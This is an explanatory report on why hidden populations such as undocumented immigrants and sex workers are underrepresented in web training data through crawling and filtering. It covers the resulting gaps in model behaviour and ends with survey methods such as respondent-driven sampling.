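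Lawenda did not examine what the blocked sites contained, and few online shops carry first-hand accounts of life without papers. Blocking may affect text about hidden populations more than text by them, because news outlets block far more often than most sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4.0% of shopping sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler, compared with 34.2% of the 3,668 news outlets they checked. The share was 55.4% among outlets that a media-rating site considers highly factual and 3.7% among those it considers least factual. Politically neutral outlets blocked the crawler much more often (58.0%) than left-leaning ones (19.6%) or right-leaning ones (4.1%).

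The remaining news could give a model a different picture of immigrants. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sorted the sites in FineWeb, a widely used English collection made from Common Crawl, by whether Democrats or Republicans had shared them on Twitter. Sites with a strongly partisan audience supplied 27.7% of the text in 2020 and 31.0% in 2025. In a sample of sentences from the right-leaning sites, the words that stood out next to "immigrant", compared with balanced sites, were "illegal", "border" and "Trump". On the left-leaning sites they were "Republicans", "border" and "detention", and neither list included words about clinics, work or rent.

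Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the shift. Its size is also uncertain, because their discussion section gives much larger increases for the periods before and after 2023. They found no general decline, since the share of FineWeb that a classifier scored as educational rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Blocking does not remove copies made earlier. More than 20% of the text collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, came from pages whose sites now block CCBot from crawling them.

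### Pages the crawler does not reach

Few of the sites missing from Common Crawl are missing because they block its crawler, CCBot. In Lawenda's random sample, 97% of the reachable Slovak sites that were not on the list did not block it. Some of them may be new or nearly empty, but the crawler also has to leave some sites out. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes Common Crawl as the largest freely available collection of web crawl data, yet each crawl covers only two to three billion pages.

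To choose them, the crawler starts from the addresses it already knows and ranks them by harmonic centrality, as Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, explain. Harmonic centrality measures how few links separate a host, meaning a site or a named part of one, from the rest of the web:

H(x) = sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other hosts y

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links needed to get from host y to host x. A host with no chain of links to x adds nothing.

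In a hypothetical web of 1,000 hosts, 100 link to a newspaper and the other 899 can reach it in two steps, so the newspaper scores 100 + 899/2, or about 550. Only one blog links to the forum where the cleaner posted. Ten hosts are two steps away, 100 are three and the remaining 888 are four, so the forum scores 1 + 10/2 + 100/3 + 888/4, or about 261. A forum with no incoming links scores zero, and a crawler that finds pages by following links would never discover it.

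One link from the newspaper would raise the cleaner's forum to about 350. But its members may not want the link, because the newspaper's readers could include immigration officers, employers and landlords. The ranking favors people who are well connected, and it may work against people in hiding because they are hiding. The Mozilla Foundation's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) makes a similar point, that the sites of digitally marginalized communities are less likely to be included because the crawler prioritizes frequently linked domains. Common Crawl chose to rank sites this way, and developers who rely on the crawl accept the result.

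In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026), a Common Crawl researcher, simulated a crawler that could collect only a tenth of the pages Common Crawl had already fetched. Taking hosts in order of centrality narrowed the collection to pages from 223 top-level domains, such as .com or .sk, compared with 422 for random order. Centrality also did not reliably find better pages, collecting between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as random order, depending on the classifier used to rate them. The simulation could not include any host that Common Crawl had never fetched, so it offers little evidence about the most isolated forums.

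Crawls miss pages on popular sites too. Common Crawl warns on its statistics page that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its page counts, because its crawler respects robots.txt and tries not to overload servers. Ostendorff estimated that one crawl left out tens of millions of good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had, with news publishers and scholarly archives prominent among the sites affected. *Data Scout* (2026), which describes a crawler for specialist subjects, checked 1,000 of the crawler's pages against Common Crawl. Common Crawl had records of 97% of the hosts but had never captured 63.2% of the pages. A well-linked site is therefore likely to be included, but a thread deep inside it can still be missing.

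The cleaner's post might also be deleted before the crawler reaches it. Paris and colleagues fitted a model to five years of Common Crawl data. In the model, about 40% of the domains available to the crawler appear in every crawl, while the rest appear in some and not others. The crawler could take months to reach a post on one of those other domains, and somebody who worries about records may delete it after a week. In that case, she caused the loss herself and probably wanted it.

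Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) suggest in *Hubs or Fringes* that hosts at the edge of the web tend to hold specialized information that central ones lack. If they are right, a small forum could be more useful for training a model than its rank implies. Ostendorff proposes ignoring rank when deciding how deeply to crawl. The crawler would fetch three pages from each host, score them with a classifier, and fetch the rest from hosts with high scores. In simulations, this yielded up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth.

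The proposed remedy could make things worse for a forum like the cleaner's. Ostendorff warns that it may reduce the share of languages, regions and kinds of content that the classifiers score poorly. Classifiers now discard such pages after the crawler has saved them, so other developers can still use them. Under the proposal, the crawler might never fetch them, and Paris and colleagues point out that no later filter can recover a page that nobody fetched.

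### What the filters remove

Developers themselves cause the losses that come from filtering. These losses are also the easiest to study, because the original pages stay in Common Crawl's archive and anyone can run a filter on them to see what it removes. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones et al., 2024) distinguishes three common methods of removing harmful text. A developer can drop whole sites that are on a blocklist, drop pages that contain forbidden words, or train a classifier to recognize abuse.

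The best-known word list is the one used for C4, an English collection built from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its makers removed every page that contained any word on this public list of obscenities and sexual terms. Longer pages are more likely to be removed under such a rule. If one sentence in a hundred contains a listed word, and the words fall at random, a five-sentence notice has about a 5% chance of removal, while a 200-sentence personal account has an 87% chance. Word lists also ignore context. Arnett and colleagues, working with old newspapers, found many uses of "bitch" in one collection, all referring to a female animal.

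*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) showed how blocklist filtering had affected C4. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) cites it as documenting that blocklists suppress non-pornographic text from queer people, sex educators and sex workers, as well as harmless mentions of body parts and identities. Arnett and colleagues also cite the study for the loss of text in African American English. Several of these groups are hidden populations in some places. Their members had accepted the risk of writing in public, but the developer then removed their text.

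Researchers have since compared different filters on the same text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven of them to five samples of about 103,000 English documents each and counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonized countries and minorities, the figures were 3.0% for women and 1.6% for men. A list of slurs and three toxicity classifiers each removed less than 1% of the mentions of any group, and nearly always more of women's than of men's. (Filters that select for quality removed far more text and hit men harder.)

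The occupations of the people removed are more relevant to hidden populations. Among Western women whom the harm filters removed, pornographic actor was the most common occupation, though it was not among the five most common before filtering. But Stranisci and Hardmeier could count only people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and those people are already well recorded. The study shows which subjects the filters target, but the effect on people who avoid records has to be inferred.

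Stranisci and colleagues came closer by also searching for words for groups, such as gender identities and nationalities. They began with 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and ran four filters on sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin. Two were word lists, C4's list of sexual words and a list of slurs called HateBase, and the other two were classifiers. They also tested three guardrails, which are models that screen a finished chatbot's prompts and answers. Guardrails don't remove training data, but comparing them with the filters shows whether text that mentions the same groups is flagged again after training.

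| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual-word list (filter) | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| HateBase slur list (filter) | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama Guard (guardrail, Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail, Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

*Results from Stranisci and colleagues, for sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged.*

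HateBase shows the opposite pattern because, as Stranisci and colleagues explain, it contains no vocabulary specific to transgender people. The sexual-word list and the three guardrails also flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men. Mentions of Central Americans had the highest rates, at 99.3% for the sexual-word list and 95.9% for Llama Guard, but the two classifiers flagged hardly any of them. Rates near 100% may mean that many of the sentences came from similar pages, such as sexual advertisements. If so, the rates are weak evidence of how a filter would treat a Honduran cleaner's account of a clinic.

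Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates in the table only among the 72,659 sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the table does not show that C4's sexual-word list removes three-quarters of everything written about transgender people. Suppose there were 10,000 sentences about each group, and the four filters together flagged 500 of those about transgender people and 1,000 of those about cisgender people. At the rates in the table, C4's list would have flagged 384 sentences about transgender people and 485 about cisgender people. It would then have removed a smaller share of all the text about transgender people, despite its much higher rate in the table.

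That is probably not what happened, given what Dodge and colleagues found in C4. The evidence is better for women, because the 2025 comparison counted all mentions, flagged or not, and the same list still removed more of the mentions of women than of the mentions of men. The 2026 audit has no such figure for transgender people.

Stranisci and colleagues also asked two linguistics students to read 500 of the sentences and decide which to remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. The researchers deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so these figures are not error rates for filters in general. The students gave the same answer 85% of the time, but they would have matched about 72% of the time by chance because both wanted to keep most sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond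 chance, was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These results show that filters remove text that some readers would keep, but people who have sold sex or lived without papers might make different choices from the two students.

The students' reasons show how hard it is to decide which sentences to remove. They marked 41 for removal because the text treated sex workers as merchandise, and 22 similar ones for keeping because sex workers would otherwise disappear from the data. One sentence they wanted to keep, which all four filters let through, began "Our call girls in Hyderabad". The word "our" suggests that an agency wrote it, not one of the women.

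Neither audit separates what a group wrote from what others wrote about it. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention a 2024 study by Lucy and colleagues that was based on website authors' descriptions of themselves, but people in hiding seldom publish such descriptions. A reasonable guess is that word lists remove more text by a hidden population than text about it. A sex worker warning others about a client may use words on the list, while a police press release about her arrest probably won't.

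Outsiders can't check any of this for most commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of how developers filtered harmful text in those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, and only a sentence or two in others.

### Why developers filter anyway

Developers have good reason to filter text from the open web, which contains a great deal of abuse, much of it aimed at the groups in this report. A model trained on that abuse is more likely to repeat it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters, small by today's standards, on differently filtered versions of the same text. Removing more of the toxic text made the models' output less toxic.

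The models also became worse at recognizing toxic text, which matters if a moderator wants to use one to protect a forum. The models that recognized it best were trained after the researchers had removed the least toxic pages instead. Heavy filtering hurt general knowledge as well. When Longpre and colleagues removed the most toxic 39% of C4, average performance on question-answering tests fell by 2.7%, although they note that having less text may explain some of the drop. Removing only the most toxic 2% did no harm on average. The harm thus depends heavily on how strict the filter is, and a developer might be able to remove the most abusive pages with little loss in performance.

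Privacy is another reason to filter, and for hidden populations it may be the more important one. A page that names an undocumented woman and says where she works could harm her more than an insult would. But a filter for abuse is a poor way to find such pages. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents in the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely to contain personal information, so removing them would also remove some private data, but they found no such link in C4.

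The four filters in the 2026 audit were not designed to detect private information. When Stranisci and colleagues ran Llama Guard on 257,210 sentences that had passed every filter, about a third of its flags were for privacy. A filter like the four in the audit could delete a sex worker's advice on condoms because of its vocabulary and keep a polite post that gives her real name and address.

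## How missing text shows in model behaviour

Suppose the cleaner in Houston still has her fever and asks a chatbot whether to go to a certain clinic, adding that the cousins were parked outside on Tuesday. The chatbot may have no information that the clinic never asks for papers, because nobody has written that on a public page. It may interpret "the cousins" as her relatives. Its reply may sound like a newspaper article about people like her. It may also give her the same advice it would give a strawberry picker in California or a graduate student whose visa ran out last month.

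A gap in the training text can have at least four effects: a model can lack facts about a group, misread its language, substitute outsiders' views for the group's own, or portray its members as alike. These effects have different causes, and new first-person text would help with some more than others.

### Training on an average

Pretraining reduces the loss, which is the average penalty per token across the whole corpus. The penalty for a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave that token before seeing it. It is one bit when p is one half and three bits when p is one eighth. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a group's text counts in proportion to its length.

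Suppose text by undocumented cleaners makes up one part in 100,000 of a corpus. A change to the model that cut the loss by a full bit on every token of that text would lower the average loss across the corpus by 0.00001 bits. A change that cut the loss by only a thousandth of a bit on every token in the corpus would lower the average a hundred times as much. A model has a limited number of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, so when they can't accommodate both changes, training tends to produce the general one.

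If the cleaners wrote nothing, the model's predictions about them don't affect its training loss. The model will still answer questions about them, but its answers have to come from text by or about other people.

### Facts that few people wrote down

Researchers have measured the lack of facts better than the other effects. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents from which a model could have learned the answer to a trivia question. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. As the number of such documents rose from 10 to 10,000, the accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% to above 55%. People who had the background text in front of them did best on the questions about obscure things, which suggests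 that those questions were not inherently harder.

Kandpal and colleagues then deleted every relevant document for a set of questions, which removed about 30% of the C4 collection, and trained a smaller model on what remained. This model did much worse than one trained on all of C4 on questions that many documents had covered, but the deletion made little difference on questions that only a few had covered, because the model trained on all of C4 already did poorly on them. A model can therefore do almost as poorly on a fact that appears on several public pages as on one that is missing from its training data.

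Switching to another web collection may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections that different teams had gathered in different ways, and found they covered the same facts to a similar degree, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

Newer models show the same pattern. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked the 8,913 references they got against bibliographic databases. For 16 models of known size, they fitted the quality of the references with a formula:

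quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters and S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, used as a proxy for the amount of training text about it. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1, and the other Greek letters are fitted constants. P and S together explained 60% of the variation. In a simpler straight-line version, ten times as many works on a topic raised quality by about 0.08.

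Because coverage enters as a logarithm, going from 50 works to 500 has the same effect in the straight-line version as going from 50,000 to 500,000. This is mildly encouraging for small groups, since a modest amount of new text would multiply what exists. But the gain shrinks near the bottom of the S-curve, where the least covered topics are. Model design matters there too. *From Data to Knowledge* (Christoph, Ploner and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on the same data and found that most did about equally well on common facts but differed notably on rare ones.

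A model may also have stored a rare fact without being able to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could complete 2,150 Wikipedia facts in their original passages and answer questions about them. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could complete 95% to 98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. Scores for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points on the completion test, but often by more than 25 on the questions. With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

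For an obscure fact on Wikipedia, better reasoning may do more good than more text, but it can't recover what the cleaner told her sister about the clinic in a voice message. A model that reasons about the clinic anyway is inferring from what clinics usually do, and Calderon and colleagues consider such answers less reliable. Giving a model the relevant page also helps, if someone has written one. *NanoKnow* (2026) found that accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that were frequent in the training data as for rare ones, and that frequency mattered less when the question came with a text.

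A model can also learn a false picture of who has a disease if people write about it mostly in connection with one group while another group suffers from it more. In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared in the Pile near words for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders. They then gave models sentences stating that patients with a disease are usually from a certain group, and ranked the groups by the probability the models assigned to each sentence.

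For 15 of the diseases, the rankings could be compared with CDC figures using Kendall's tau. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair of groups in the same order, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half. Tau was near zero for models of every size trained only on the Pile, so their rankings were unrelated to who gets the diseases. Among other models, including Llama 3, the highest tau was 0.33 and the median was −0.05.

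The models' rankings were usually closer to the Pile's word counts than to the CDC figures, but this is limited evidence of copying. For race, a model's ranking and the counts seldom put the same group first. The counts are also rough. White was the most-mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases, but Chen and colleagues had no practical way to exclude phrases such as "white blood cells". The CDC figures come from a household survey, which misses people who don't live in households. *Cross-Care* provides good evidence that the models had not learned how common diseases are among real patients, but much less clear evidence of where their rankings came from.

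### Language that a model misreads

A model learns what a word means from the words around it, so when one sense of a word is rare in the corpus, the model tends to interpret the word in its more common sense. This can also happen with the language of people who don't avoid being recorded, such as doctors, who write many notes that are kept private. *How does my language model understand clinical text?* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) found that models handled medical jargon better the more often it appeared in large training collections, and that jargon common in doctors' notes was often rare in those collections.

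*SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) covers the slang of queer communities, some of whose members hide. The researchers collected terms from Wiktionary and specialist glossaries and searched for them in film and television subtitles, Reddit posts and podcast transcripts. They found 197,958 examples, most of them false matches, because words such as "mother" and "read" usually have their ordinary meanings. After a language model sorted the examples, the researchers labeled 5,973 by hand and kept 3,405 that were harmless and used a term in its queer sense. These cover more than 500 terms from over 20 communities.

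Thirty-three volunteers from queer communities then labeled 20 examples each. Their agreement with the lead annotator, corrected for chance and where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.79 on what a term meant, 0.66 on whether a sentence was harmful, and 0.22 on whether its author belonged to the group. So even readers who know the slang have trouble telling first-person text from third-party text, which makes it harder for a developer to measure how much of each a corpus contains.

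Veloso and colleagues measured how well models predict the slang in bits per byte. This is the training penalty again, added up over a passage and divided by the passage's length in bytes, with about one byte to an English letter:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(text) ÷ number of bytes

P(text) is the probability that the model gives to the whole passage. A lower score in bits per byte means a higher probability, which is better. A 100-letter sentence is about a thousand times as probable at 0.9 bits per byte as at 1. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split text into different tokens. The measure is indirect, because a model can predict a phrase without handling its meaning correctly.

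The researchers applied the slang test to models with a billion parameters, trained on 25 different collections of text. They also ran WinoQueer, a bias test based on the concerns of queer people, which counts how often a model gives the more prejudiced of two sentences the higher probability. Models with less bias tended to be worse at the slang, but the correlation was only −0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.67 to 0.07, so it may be due to chance. Even if it is, some models score as fairly unbiased and still predict the community's language badly.

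One possible reason is that a model trained on very little text about a group does not strongly favour either sentence, and so appears fair. Veloso and colleagues suggest another reason, that the collections with the most queer slang also contain more prejudice or more text by outsiders. In either case, a good score on a bias test does not show that a model has learned much about a group.

All the models did worse on nonbinary and drag slang than on the slang of other queer communities. With each of the 25 collections, they also did worse on slang from African-American and Latine communities than on slang with no particular ethnic origin. The test sentences may explain some of these gaps, since all the models were tested on the same ones and a rambling podcast is harder to predict than a film subtitle.

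Collections that included Common Crawl text generally gave better results than those that included FineWeb, which is a filtered selection from Common Crawl. Quality filters may be part of the cause, since they might discard conversational pages along with spam. Toxicity filters may also contribute, because the classifier used to clean one open corpus flagged 7.8% of the SLAyiNG examples, all of which the annotators had judged harmless. To find out, someone would have to train the same model with and without each filter.

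Veloso and colleagues continued pretraining the model OLMo-1B on SLAyiNG. Its score on the slang improved by 0.27 bits per byte, and its WinoQueer bias fell for every community. The fall in bias is the more interesting result because WinoQueer's sentences come from a different source. Assuming 20 words a sentence, SLAyiNG is about as long as a short novel, so a little well-chosen text had a visible effect on a small model. Veloso and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to large models.

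Outsiders can look up much of the slang in SLAyiNG, which comes from forums, podcasts and films. By contrast, a code that immigrants use to warn each other about a raid stops working once outsiders can look it up, for example in Wiktionary.

### Outsiders' views in place of a group's own

People leave out what they take for granted. In *Introducing MARB*, Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez (2025) give the example of two photo captions, one describing "a little girl" and the other "an Asian girl". The writer evidently treated white as the default. They tested six language models and found signs of the same pattern, especially in sentences about women. Someone writing about her own fever has little reason to mention her immigration status, and good reason to leave it out if she has no papers.

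Suppose a corpus contains 200 posts about illness by undocumented women and 100 news stories about these women. If the word "undocumented" appears in 5% of the posts and 90% of the stories, the women wrote two-thirds of the documents but only 10 of the 100 that contain the word. A model prompted to answer as an undocumented woman will therefore draw mostly on what reporters wrote. A shortage of first-person text makes this problem worse, but it can arise without one.

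*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) reports studies with 3,200 people that tested whether models sound like outsiders. Members of 16 demographic groups answered questions as themselves, and outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then told four models to answer from a member's perspective, collected 100 answers to each question, and checked whether these were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations. They compared the answers on six measures of similarity, including overlap in wording and closeness in meaning.

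| Identity in the prompt | What life is like in the group | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

*Comparisons in which the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations, from Wang and colleagues. Each combines one model, one question and one measure.*

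In one case, GPT-4 answered a question about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, and it focused on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. A real person with impaired vision would probably have talked about immigration itself.

The comparisons are not independent, because the six measures describe the same answers. The top row is also hard to explain by missing text. White Americans have written a great deal, yet on the question about daily life the models sounded more like outsiders when answering as them than as either of the other two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that White people rarely mention their own race, while other people do mention that someone is White. This suggests that the racial label in the prompt is the cause, and another of their experiments supports this. When they replaced "Black man" or "Black woman" in the prompt with a name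 such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of Black participants. Using a name would not work for the cleaner, since no name indicates that someone lacks papers.

Wang and colleagues ran their models in the summer of 2023, but later models have similar faults. According to Penn State, researchers asked more than 1,500 AI personas, generated with models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5, to describe themselves, and the personas used more stereotyped language than real people did. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) found that models answered in a language other than English up to 10.5% of the time when playing Hispanic people, and at most 0.8% of the time for other racial groups. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) reports that both models and human respondents expressed more negative stereotypes of these minorities when answering survey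 questions.

Outsiders' views can also enter through the prompt. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on invented medical notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis or fibromyalgia. Each note had a neutral version and versions with up to 21 stigmatizing phrases, which expressed doubt, blame or contempt but changed none of the medical facts. For example, a neutral note might state that a patient still had severe pain, while the stigmatizing version described him as "insisting" that he did. The models then chose among four treatments.

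A single stigmatizing sentence in the note shifted the models' choices toward less treatment, and more sentences shifted them further. Language expressing doubt reduced treatment the most, while language expressing blame most worsened the attitudes the models expressed on a questionnaire meant for clinicians. The patient's race, age and gender had far less effect than the wording. Having the models reason at length reduced the effect of the wording but didn't remove it, and having them first rewrite the note in neutral terms helped less than reasoning did.

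This may be prejudice, although a doctor's doubts might be a reason for caution, because several of the phrases carried no medical information. One said a patient had decided on his diagnosis after a Google search, where the neutral version mentioned his own research. Physicians also treat patients less actively after reading notes like these, so the models may have learned the habit from human text. The experiment can't confirm that, because the stigma was in the prompt and nobody varied the training data. The result matters for hidden populations because someone who rarely sees a doctor has a short medical record, and one hostile sentence could make up a good part of it.

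### Members who all sound alike

In the study by Wang and colleagues, all four models gave less varied answers than people from the same group, on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. The models' answers about life as a non-binary person repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Some non-binary participants pointed out that pronouns are more complicated than that, and one used both "he" and "they".

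The training loss rewards a model for matching the disagreement among writers, so Wang and colleagues are only partly right to blame it on the grounds that, as they argue, it rewards the likeliest text. In the group of 10,000 people, 70% of those who write trust clinics. A model that gave trust a probability of 99% would have an average loss of about 2.0 bits on their answers, while one that gave it 70% would have a loss of 0.88 bits, the lowest possible. If 100 answers were drawn from the second model, about 30 would express a lack of trust in clinics.

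A low temperature, the setting that controls how random the output is, can also reduce variety. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the 70% becomes 84%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. But this can't explain what Wang and colleagues found, because they used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. When they raised it to 1.4 for GPT-4, the answers turned into nonsense and were still less varied in meaning than people's.

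Missing text is a better explanation when the group is small. If a corpus has a thousand passages about undocumented immigrants in detention and two about those who own bakeries, a model barely lowers its loss by learning how the bakers differ. Adding a bakery to the prompt will then change the setting of the model's response but little else. In a hidden population, even a model that perfectly reproduced the opinions of those who write would miss whatever variety exists among those who never do.

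Models can get a population's average answer roughly right while losing much of the variation among its members' answers, as *Population Fidelity* (2026) notes. This loss may be greater for some groups than for others. *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous* (2024) describes models portraying subordinate groups as less varied than dominant ones, and compares this to a similar bias in people.

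### Missing text or later tuning

A chatbot's answers also depend on the tuning that follows pretraining, which may affect them in ways that have little to do with missing text. If the people who rate answers prefer cautious, typical replies, tuning can make those replies more common even when the model has learned from many different accounts. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), summarizing earlier research, reports that models' answers are less diverse than people's, especially in models tuned to follow instructions.

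Wang and colleagues tried to rule out tuning as the cause by including Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, whose makers had removed moralizing answers from its tuning data. This model's answers were also too uniform. But it was still tuned on example answers, so the result shows only that moralizing examples are not the whole cause. A cleaner test compares a base model with tuned versions of the same model. If the base model already makes the mistake, the cause probably lies in pretraining.

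Chen and colleagues made that comparison for Llama 2's disease rankings. Two common tuning methods left the order of racial groups almost unchanged. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer, and further pretraining on medical text both changed the order noticeably, but neither brought the rankings closer to real prevalence.

The evidence that pretraining is responsible is strongest for facts and language. Kandpal and colleagues changed only the training text, and accuracy fell. The models in the slang study differed mainly in their training collections. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) also found that models trained on different collections varied in which ethnic and age groups they tended to prescribe opioids to, although the pattern also depended on the model's design. For outsiders' views and lost variety, most of the evidence comes from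 finished chatbots, so it is unknown how much of the effect is due to missing text.

If tuning has made a chatbot repeat the same advice to every immigrant, collecting more of their stories could put them at risk without fixing the problem. A developer could first check whether the base model also repeats that advice.

### The groups that researchers have tested

*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on how well language models represent different groups of people. Twenty-nine percent of the studies reached positive conclusions, but 30% of those had neither compared several demographic categories nor looked at subgroups within one. Fewer than half of the papers that reported subgroups included marginalized ones. More than a third of all the papers did not define the population their findings applied to, and most of the others studied only the United States.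 Sen and colleagues conclude that researchers overestimate how representative the models are.

The groups that researchers include tend to be stigmatized but visible online. Wang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and chose identities partly according to whom they could find there. People who avoid being recorded are unlikely to open an account. Veloso and colleagues relied on public posts and broadcasts. Huang and colleagues chose heavily stigmatized illnesses, but disclosing an illness such as fibromyalgia doesn't put anyone at risk of deportation.

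None of these experiments tested what models get wrong about undocumented immigrants, sex workers or homeless people. People who use drugs come up only indirectly. The opioid study was about which patients would get a prescription, and *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma* (2025) was about how text written by a model affects readers' attitudes to opioid addiction, rather than the model's accuracy about people with it.

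The effects probably run in the same direction for hidden populations. A model should learn fewer facts from fewer documents, and people for whom a label is dangerous have more reason to leave it out of what they write. The size of the effects could be quite different, though, and studies of queer slang or blind volunteers can't establish it. Measuring it would require comparing the model's answers with true answers from the people themselves. KFF's figures on avoided care could serve as a first comparison, but a model may have memorized them. A better test would use unpublished answers from a sample of undocumented immigrants, which researchers would have to draw without a list of the population.

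## How survey researchers sample and count hidden populations

Researchers who have no list of undocumented immigrants to survey can ask the immigrants to recruit one another. The usual method is respondent-driven sampling (RDS), which Heckathorn introduced in 1997. *Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (Goel and Salganik, 2010) reports that researchers had by then used RDS in more than 120 studies in over 20 countries, and that the CDC relied on it to help track HIV. RDS estimates what share of a hidden population has some trait, such as an infection or a distrust of clinics, but estimating the population's size takes other methods.

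### Seeds, coupons and waves

Gile, Beaudry and colleagues (2018) describe the standard procedure in *Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*. A researcher starts with two to ten members of the group whom she can already reach, called seeds. She looks for seeds who differ from one another and whom others in the group respect, because their support helps persuade other members that the study is safe. Each seed answers the questionnaire and gets about three numbered coupons to hand to other members. Members who bring a coupon to the study office form the first wave. They answer the questionnaire and get their own coupons to recruit the second wave, and recruitment continues in this way until the sample is large enough.

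Participants earn one payment for the interview and another for each person they recruit. *Inconsistent condom use among men who have sex with men in Brazil* describes a survey in 12 cities that paid each man 25 reais (about $7) for taking part and the same again for each of up to three recruits. Starting from six seeds in each city, the survey recruited 4,176 men. The second payment gives participants a reason to persuade their friends, who may trust them more than a stranger. The cleaner in Houston would probably ignore a flyer from a university, but she might go to an interview her sister had already been to.

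Nobody has to name a friend, because staff can tell from the coupon numbers who recruited whom. They never learn about a person who throws a coupon away. The limit of three coupons each also helps statistically, because it keeps one sociable seed from filling the sample with her own friends and forces the recruitment chains further into the group.

### Correcting for the number of contacts

Coupons are more likely to reach people who know many others in the hidden population. A woman who knows 20 other undocumented immigrants has four times as many people who could give her a coupon as a woman who knows five.

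Imagine a single coupon that passes from hand to hand forever, each holder giving it to one of her contacts at random. Suppose that, at some moment, each person's chance of holding it is her number of contacts divided by D, the total of everybody's contacts. A woman with 20 contacts holds it with a chance of 20/D and gives it to any particular one of them with a chance of 1/20, so it passes along that tie with a chance of 1/D. The same is true of every other tie. A woman with five contacts will therefore receive the coupon with a chance of 5/D, which was also her chance of holding it a moment earlier. Volz and Heckathorn (2008), in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, rely on the fact that the process settles into this balance wherever it starts, as long as the group is well connected. A person's chance of selection is then proportional to her number of contacts,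 and their estimator divides by that number:

estimated share = Σ(yᵢ/dᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/dᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if participant i has the trait and 0 if not, dᵢ is the number of group members the participant knows, and both sums run over the sample.

In a sample of ten immigrants, six trust clinics and have 20 contacts each, and four distrust clinics and have five contacts each. The unweighted share who trust clinics is 60%. If each person is weighted by one divided by their number of contacts, the six have a total weight of 6 × 1/20, or 0.3, and the four have a total weight of 4 × 1/5, or 0.8, so the weighted share is 0.3 ÷ 1.1, or 27%. If everyone reported twice as many contacts as they had, the estimate would stay the same, because every weight would halve. But if only the four who distrust clinics cautiously reported three contacts instead of five, the estimate would fall to 18%.

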